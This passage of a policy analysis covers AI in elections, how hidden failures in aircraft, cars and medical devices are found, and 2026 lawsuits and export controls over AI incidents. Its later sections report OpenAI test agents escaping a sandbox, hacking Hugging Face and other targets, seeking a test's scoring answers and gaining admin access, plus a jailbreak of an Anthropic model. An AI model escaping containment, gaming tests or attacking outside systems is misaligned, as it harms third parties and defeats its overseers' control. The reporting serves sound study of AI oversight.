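A state can instead pass a law specifically on deepfakes. NHPR reports that about 30 states have such laws covering campaign ads, though not all of them require a disclaimer. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the use of AI in politics is unregulated at the federal level.

The Constitution limits what these laws can do. American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and the Supreme Court has held that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. In 2024 California prohibited materially deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. The law allowed labeled parody, but Kohls said the required label would have filled his screen.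 A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025 as a violation of free speech. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

A narrower law might survive, such as one limited to false statements about when and where to vote. Disclosure rules are also easier to defend than bans, but the Ossoff video shows that they may achieve little. The video carried a small notice that AI had generated it. The CBS News report *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* said the notice kept it within Georgia and federal law. The state Republican Party then cited the label as proof that the video was satire. Labels also don't seem to weaken an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research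 in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

European law puts more of the burden on platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The act was not written specifically for AI, and it applies whether a network of fake accounts spreads deepfakes or other false claims. Eleven days after the Romanian annulment, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok under the act.

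Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has also required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. Obvious satire and art need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work. Companies that provide AI generators must mark their output in a form that software can detect, with some extra time for generators already on the market. The disclosure duty does not cover people acting privately, and a forger who wants to be believed will not comply. Labeling may help mainly by letting platforms find much of the AI content automatically, if honest users and large companies mark their output reliably. But people could also start to trust whatever has no mark.

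### Is this a catastrophic harm?

Election manipulation is hard to group with a pandemic or a hidden failure in a hospital. It happens often in small forms, so legislators can learn from actual cases. People dispute its severe form, a stolen national election, even after the event. American frontier-AI statutes don't cover election manipulation. Much of what worries people about AI in elections is also speech that the law deliberately protects, whereas no one has a constitutional right to release a pathogen.

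One argument for still including synthetic media is that its damage accumulates. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told AFP that people doubting everything, dismissing real recordings and tuning out may be a greater danger than people believing the fakes. Politicians can exploit this doubt, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. On this view, trust in elections could fail gradually, without any incident large enough to trigger a law, and the harm would be very severe if losers no longer accepted defeat.

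Evidence that deepfakes reduce trust in the vote count is thin so far. In a University of California San Diego survey cited by NHPR, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. That measures worry about deepfakes, not lost trust in the count, and some of the worry may come from warnings about deepfakes.

Skeptics reply that AI is a minor cause. Congress tried to pass a law against faked political photographs in 1912, after a con man used a doctored picture of himself with President Taft, according to WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025). In 2024, the News Literacy Project found that cheap fakes, such as slowed-down videos and real pictures with false captions, were about seven times as common as AI-generated ones. Politicians can also damage trust without fakes. The claim that the 2020 American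 election was stolen reached nearly everyone in the country because a president repeated it.

This reply is convincing about the past, and it implies that a rule aimed only at AI would leave most political deception untouched. It is less convincing about a future in which voters can't recognize fakes. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 they won't be able to tell AI ads from real ones. Even then, rules about platforms, political advertising and election procedures seem better suited to the problem than rules designed to prevent mass casualties.

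The case for dedicated rules on AI developers is stronger when a developer, or someone with access to its model, tilts the answers of a chatbot that millions already use. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain leverage over political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. These companies would already have an audience. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. In the earlier example of a state with 5 million voters, that is a million people. If one in 100 of them switched candidates, the margin would move by 20,000 votes, twice the margin in that example.

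There is no good evidence that any company has slanted a model's answers about candidates in an election. But a slight slant would leave no forged recording for journalists to expose, and each voter would see only their own conversation. To detect it before people voted, someone would have to ask the model matched questions about both candidates many times.

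## Observation of safety-critical systems: failures that stay hidden

A slanted chatbot could mislead voters without leaving any evidence for journalists to find. Aircraft, cars and medical devices are easier to monitor, because a crash or an injury is usually visible and somebody often has a legal duty to report it. This makes them a good test of how well observation uncovers a hidden fault before it does serious harm. The first obstacle is that a fault that rarely causes failures produces very little data.

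### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it relies on the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. A hospital that has treated 3,000 patients without a dosing error can therefore be 95% confident only that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

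In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing a lower rate would take about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. At best, a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would show a lower injury rate.

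Showing that an aircraft system meets the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours requires three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft would need 34 years, and they would be carrying passengers during the test. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can establish such a rate. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the faults that remain are the ones that take longest to find. Strictly speaking, each repair also restarts the count, because the earlier hours were flown with different software.

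A system with a good overall record can also have a much higher failure rate for a small group. If a hospital treats 30,000 patients without a known dosing error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 10,000. But if 300 of those patients belong to an uncommon group, the bound for that group is 1 in 100. These bounds assume that somebody recognizes every failure. In the dosing example from the beginning of this subject, the deaths looked ordinary to the doctors, so their records would have shown no dosing errors.

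### What regulators do instead

When regulators can't measure a system's failure rate, they look at how engineers built it. Aviation's main software standard requires engineers to link the most critical code to written requirements and test each condition that can affect a decision, a practice called design assurance. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that reliability can be measured in some cases, but that standards are unlikely to require this because it isn't practical in all of them. A company that only follows the standard may then miss chances to reduce the risk. Design assurance also suits ordinary software better than modern AI, because an engineer can read a rule in a flight computer but can't trace each of a neural network's billions of numbers to a requirement.

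Redundancy means having a second component take over when the first one fails. Suppose each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is better than the aviation target. But if one failure in a hundred comes from a fault that both computers share, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the target allows. Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could justify assuming independence for software, even when separate teams write each version. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

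Companies can also release a change to a few users first and watch for problems. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company, which carries traffic for many websites, released software in stages but sent configuration changes to data centers in hundreds of cities at once. Two such changes caused outages in late 2025, including one made in a hurry to protect customers from a newly discovered software flaw. Staged release limits the damage from a fault that appears quickly, but it does little about one that appears only in rare conditions months later.

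Some regulators, including Britain's nuclear regulator, require a safety case that combines all this evidence. Each method replaces part of the impossible test with a judgment about the design, so the result depends heavily on who makes the judgment and how much they know.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation already has a specialist agency that must approve a design before the public uses it, which many supporters of AI regulation want for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

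Both crashes involved new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. When that sensor gave a false reading, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

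The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized what was happening, and the plane landed safely. It took off the next morning with a different crew and crashed 13 minutes later.

The FAA had long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve some designs on its behalf. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the agency at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process delegated final approval back to Boeing. The agency first analyzed the software in detail in January 2019, after the first crash. Several of its engineers told investigators that until then they had not had a full picture of how MCAS worked (The Columbian).

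The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight." The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, was less harsh, but its finding may be more worrying. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established approval process, and the FAA still misunderstood the software. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old aircraft model.

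Observation after approval was also too slow. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had warned pilots and was waiting for Boeing's new software when the second plane crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had.

The law required the plane to be approved before it could fly, but the review missed the fault, and the grounding came after 346 deaths. When the FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and let pilots override it. That December, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software and giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge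 that it had deceived the FAA. Reform was incomplete, however. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests during the re-approval, and the Transportation Department's inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one on new technology in existing designs.

MCAS was ordinary software that followed written rules, and an expert with all the documents could have found the fault by reading them. That makes the case a discouraging precedent for AI models that nobody can check this way. It does not show that advance approval is useless, though, because nobody has a list of the crashes that the FAA prevented by rejecting other designs.

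### Driverless and partly automated cars

In most of the United States, a company can put a car on the road without advance approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) orders or negotiates recalls when it finds a defect. California also requires permits for driverless cars. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

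Both systems applied to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi then pulled over toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

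Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise blamed a poor internet connection for part of the confusion. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million, and Cruise paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. The fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the business by the time it stopped funding it in December 2024. The suspension mattered much more because it kept the cars off California's roads while engineers looked for the fault.

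The permit had not prevented the crash, and the reporting rule worked badly because the company, which knew the most about what happened, left out the most important fact. But rules written for automated vehicles still let officials act after one injury, before there were more.

Tesla was held accountable mainly through ordinary liability law. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a couple standing beside a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver admitted he was careless. In August 2025 a federal jury nevertheless found Tesla one-third responsible, partly because Autopilot could operate on roads it was not designed for. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million,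 and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages were nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, which is within the single-digit guideline that is a problem for Weil's proposal.

Supporters of existing law can cite this verdict as proof that juries will hold a developer responsible even when a human was at fault. But it came more than six years after the death, and the families' lawyers had to hire an expert to recover data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find the data. NHTSA acted sooner than the court, though also after people had died. It investigated a series of Autopilot crashes and negotiated a recall of about two million cars in December 2023.

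The best robotaxi data come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company did the comparison itself, but the difference is large and the raw crash reports are public. The evidence on deaths was weaker. Even if the cars had caused none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the national rate. A growing fleet will eventually drive the mileage Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it will do so on public streets, after the decision to release the cars, which the test was supposed to inform.

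Those miles are also weak evidence about a fault that a new update might introduce into every car at once. In late 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were repeatedly driving past stopped school buses, and it could prove this because the buses had cameras. Violations continued after a software update, and Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles to fix the problem. NHTSA had opened an investigation before any child was hurt. This is about the best outcome one can expect from observation, and it depended on the failure being easy to recognize and on cameras that happened to be pointing at it.

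### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025. Most reached the market after the manufacturer showed that the new device was substantially equivalent to an older one, often without a new clinical trial. Manufacturers must then report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days.

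Before anyone reports that a medical AI device failed, a doctor has to suspect the device. Boris Babic and colleagues looked for reports on 823 AI devices that the FDA had authorized between 2010 and 2023. They found 943, and over 98% of them concerned fewer than five devices. It is more likely that many failures looked like ordinary illness or a doctor's mistake than that the other devices hardly ever failed. A doctor who learns that a tumor was missed on a scan, for example, may not know that software missed it.

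A warning tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, closely resembled the hypothetical dosing system. Epic, which makes hospital record software, had supplied it to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Doctors at the University of Michigan checked its predictions against the records of about 27,700 patients and reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It had also raised alerts during 18% of hospital stays, which wasted doctors' time. Epic disputed the method and later changed the tool. No regulator had found the problem, and the researchers could find it only because they had a large set of records and decided to look.

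Advance clearance does not guarantee that anyone will look for hidden failures, either. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen through a finger, had been used in hospitals for decades with FDA clearance when researchers compared their readings with blood samples in 2020. Among patients whose reading seemed acceptable, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had dangerously low oxygen. The FDA proposed stricter testing across skin tones in January 2025. These devices contain no AI, but as in the dosing example, the harm was spread thinly over many hospitals and concentrated in one group.

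Under medical device law, regulators can therefore act before harm, through clearance, and after it, through reports and recalls. But the law mostly lacks a duty to keep checking whether a device's answers are correct once hospitals are using it.

### The outages of November 2026

Shared technology adds another difficulty, because one hidden fault can affect many organizations at once. In November 2026 several well-known systems failed within a week. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) lists the causes that companies and officials gave:

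| Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft (email and workplace tools) | A latent defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
| FAA (national halt to departures) | A malfunction in its telecommunications network |
| JPMorgan Chase (payments) | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| Apple (music, app store and support services) | An internal update |
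| National Security Agency (classified network) | Scheduled maintenance |

United Airlines and Marriott had problems too. Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its outage, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool had played no role in the flight stoppage. Nobody has shown that an AI agent caused any of these failures.

Some experts distrusted the denials. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how organizations that didn't yet know the cause could know it wasn't an attack (Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*). The question was fair, but a cluster of failures is weak evidence of a common cause. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports that one researcher found the run was probably the worst since 2013, so something similar had happened before anyone had a capable AI agent.

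The more plausible link to AI is indirect. AI tools now find software flaws much faster than people did, and companies rush to install patches before criminals can exploit the flaws. Microsoft patched more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025, according to a security firm cited in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, who had spoken to experts at JPMorgan, Apple and the National Security Agency, blamed this rush for the growing number of outages, but said there was no evidence linking the FAA's case to AI (WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026)).

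The evidence for the patching explanation is strongest for the National Security Agency. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching had stopped some of its systems from restarting, though the agency mentioned only maintenance. For the other organizations, the explanation is an informed guess.

The FAA's failure shows most clearly how a backup can fail along with the system it protects. On October 21, a technician for L3Harris, a contractor, tried to install a router at a remote site in Arkansas and gave up. He tried again on November 13, unaware that the main fiber-optic line had a fault, and forced the installation through. The router then flooded a backup copper line with messages, which spread across the network (MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026)). Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centers reported unreliable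 radar and radio signals, at times on both their primary and backup lines. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

The FAA stopped departures for more than four hours, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines canceled over 18,000 flights in three days, though not all because of the stoppage (Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026)). The agency could choose an expensive disruption over a dangerous one because the controllers could see that something was wrong. Operators don't have that choice when a system gives plausible wrong answers, because they can't see that it has failed.

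The FAA both regulates and operates this system. Its chief told Congress that the agency had introduced safeguards after a similar router problem in 2009, but that he did not think they had been effective (WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*). Duffy asked for an independent investigation of the contractor and an audit of the agency's oversight, again after the failure.

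Sharing a supplier can make the worst day far worse without making failures more frequent. If 100 hospitals run separate systems that each fail one day a year, they lose 100 hospital-days in total, mostly on different days, and patients can go elsewhere. If all 100 use one system that fails one day a year, they lose the same 100 hospital-days, but all on the same day. Switching to another supplier helps only if that supplier does not depend on the same underlying technology, and Daily Sabah's *Too connected?* reports experts' warnings that backups and alternative suppliers may have the same weaknesses.

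### Are sector regulators enough?

Aviation's long-term record supports those who would rely on existing sector regulators. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Airlines have to report serious incidents, an independent board investigates them, and pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment. The 737 MAX was a terrible failure of this system, but investigators found the cause, and the fix reached every plane. Sector regulators also understand how people use a product. An AI developer's tests can't establish whether a dosing tool is safe on a busy hospital ward at night, and a general AI agency would probably know less about wards than the FDA does.

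This record is a good reason to leave the dosing system and the driverless car mainly to existing agencies, with better monitoring after release. The problems with the sepsis tool and the pulse oximeter came from inattention, which a health regulator could correct without any law on frontier models.

This argument is weaker when hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same general-purpose model. Suppose the model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 100,000 uses, and regulators in ten sectors each review 30,000 uses. Each regulator has only about a 26% chance of seeing the mistake, and one that sees it once will probably take it for a local error. Someone who reviewed all 300,000 uses would have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and would see it three times on average.

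EU financial regulators have dealt with part of this problem. The Digital Operational Resilience Act lets them directly oversee technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) mentions the act in connection with a Google Cloud failure that disrupted European payments. In November 2025 the regulators named the first 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But their powers concern risks to finance, so a fault that showed up only in hospitals would fall outside them, even if it came from one of these suppliers.

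The EU's AI Act applies one set of duties across many sectors, based on what an AI system is for. Providers of "high-risk" systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, allow for human oversight, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses, such as hiring and the safety components of power grids, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The grid software from the opening example would therefore come under these duties eight months before the dosing system, which Europe's medical device rules continue to cover in the meantime.

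The high-risk rules depend on a system's purpose, so they are awkward to apply to a general-purpose model. A company that turns such a model into a dosing product takes on the duties of a provider. It is less clear who has those duties when a doctor asks an ordinary chatbot about a dose. Regulators could still combine incident reports from different sectors if each report identified the model and its version, but a hospital that bought a finished product may not know which model or version it uses.

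## Case reports: AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by itself, for instance by running code or using websites. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called it "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The damage was small, but officials now had to apply existing law to a kind of event that skeptics had been able to dismiss as speculation.

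### The attack on Hugging Face

Delangue's company, Hugging Face, runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, mainly using an internal research model with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they reached the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

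Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The only customer content they found the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to OpenAI's test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents were not trying to harm Hugging Face.

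This leaves no obvious defendant for a criminal case. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. California accuses OpenAI of carelessness and deception, not of ordering the attack, so a prosecutor would have trouble proving intent.

A negligence claim looks much easier. The attack closely resembles van der Merwe and colleagues' example of the escaped computer worm. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That admission is the same sort of evidence as the postponed filter in the railway station example. But only those who suffered a loss could bring such a claim, and Hugging Face's known losses seem too small for damages to be much of a deterrent.

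### Other breaches

California's lawyers cite other incidents involving RubyGems, which distributes software code, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. They say OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and they refer to attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. In another incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

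OpenAI tightened its security after July, though on September 20 another agent left its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the state, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in.

Other developers have reported similar breaches. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, and that one model had written a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they should not have.

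### Twenty-seven incidents, or more than eighty

By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control, cases in which its agents went beyond what it had authorized. The state says the company privately admitted to more than 80 in total.

The larger figure counts losses of control during testing, according to the state's description of OpenAI's own account. Many of these may have harmed nobody outside the company, and the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful cyberattacks. Bonta's phrase "80 known incidents" doesn't make clear the difference between losing control of an agent in testing and a successful attack.

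People outside the company also don't know how many tests produced the 80 losses of control. If there were 1,000 tests, the failure rate would be 8%, which would be alarming. If there were a million, it would be 0.008%, which might be better than most people expected.

Most of the count also depends on companies looking for incidents and disclosing them. In September OpenAI disclosed six more and introduced a process for employees to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, adds that the company planned a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intended. A company that searches its records thoroughly can find more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its agents behave better, so ranking developers by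 the number they have disclosed would be a mistake.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from these cases is even harder. Suppose all 80 losses of control were independent and none came near California's threshold for a catastrophe. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3/80, or nearly 4%, on the share of such incidents that would be catastrophic. At 80 incidents a year, the record would be compatible with three catastrophes a year or with none ever happening. The incidents are strong evidence that agents can attack outsiders without being ordered to, but they provide almost no evidence about how often such an attack would kill people.

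### What California has to prove

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and on September 29 served a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). On November 16, four months after Hugging Face made the attack public, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The heading of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, both much older than frontier AI.

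The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that any customer believed the false statement or lost money because of it. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured people it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment.

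Hugging Face was not harmed as OpenAI's customer, which is a difficulty under consumer protection law. This claim avoids it because the alleged deception concerns the public at large. But the state has fewer statements to challenge as deceptive when a developer promises little about its testing, unless a statute requires the developer to publish a safety plan, as California's now does for the largest developers.

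The second claim is public nuisance, which courts have traditionally applied to things like blocked roads and foul smoke. The state must show that the conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, and that it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court decides what is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. California says the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

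A break-in at one company would hardly affect a considerable number of people, so Bonta has to rely on the wider pattern and the danger of worse attacks. His lawyers write that almost any product or service that uses a computer or the internet could be at risk. OpenAI could answer that a risk of future attacks is not yet a nuisance, and that society badly needs tests of whether AI models can hack. The state's best response is probably that it objects only to testing without adequate safeguards.

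Foreseeability should be less of a problem, because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and the state now uses those warnings against the company.

Earlier attempts to extend public nuisance law have had mixed results. California cities and counties used it to win a $305 million settlement from lead paint makers, but the case took from 2000 to 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought nuisance law should not be used to regulate products.

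### What the state could win

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the unlawful conduct (an injunction) and abate the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up the profits from any misconduct. KPBS also mentions monetary damages, but the title of the complaint lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Hugging Face would not necessarily be compensated if California won.

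The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. That is 0.2% of the cost of the $200 million precaution in the earlier example, so the penalty would have little effect on a developer's decision to buy it.

But the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each misleading statement to each customer, the penalties could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, counting thousands of marketing communications as separate violations. These penalties are poorly suited to discouraging escapes, because they are small for an escaped agent even though they could be large for false advertising.

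The injunction could matter more than the money because it could prevent further harm. A judge might order OpenAI to isolate its tests better or to have people watch them. In effect the order would work like a regulation, but the judge would need outside experts to write it, and it would not bind Anthropic, Meta or anyone else.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned agents (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). In August, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" (quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it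 endangered the public by building AI* (2026)).

The first point has some merit. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar organizations have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But the tugboat case shows that a whole industry can be careless, so the argument is a better reason to adopt a general rule than to excuse a company from liability.

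OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, but the state says the company answered its subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Now that California has sued, its lawyers can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce more documents. But the complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, so other developers may decide to disclose less, at least where no law requires disclosure.

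No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. Bonta repeated the accusations in his November 22 newsletter, which seems to be the latest public development (The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*).

Eight other attorneys general had already sued OpenAI on October 14, each in their own state, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Those cases are mainly about conversations with a chatbot, although the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) suggests that they also involve hacking.

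A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it should not count as a response to the attack.

### How Washington suspended two models

The federal government had acted much faster in June, and before any known harm. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. Officials feared that foreign military or intelligence agencies could misuse the models.

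News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) describes an export control order that required a license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. American export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The department's general authority for such controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress did not write for AI models.

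The order did not restrict American customers, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it had to exclude foreign nationals, including some of its own staff (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Presumably it had no quick way to tell which users were American. Export controls can therefore stop a domestic release, at least when the developer cannot separate its customers by nationality.

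The suspension ended through negotiation. Anthropic said that the order rested on a misunderstanding and that the company had found only minor weaknesses of a kind that other available models shared. After two weeks the department let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned to general use, but only vetted organizations got access to Mythos 5. No court reviewed whether the order was legal.

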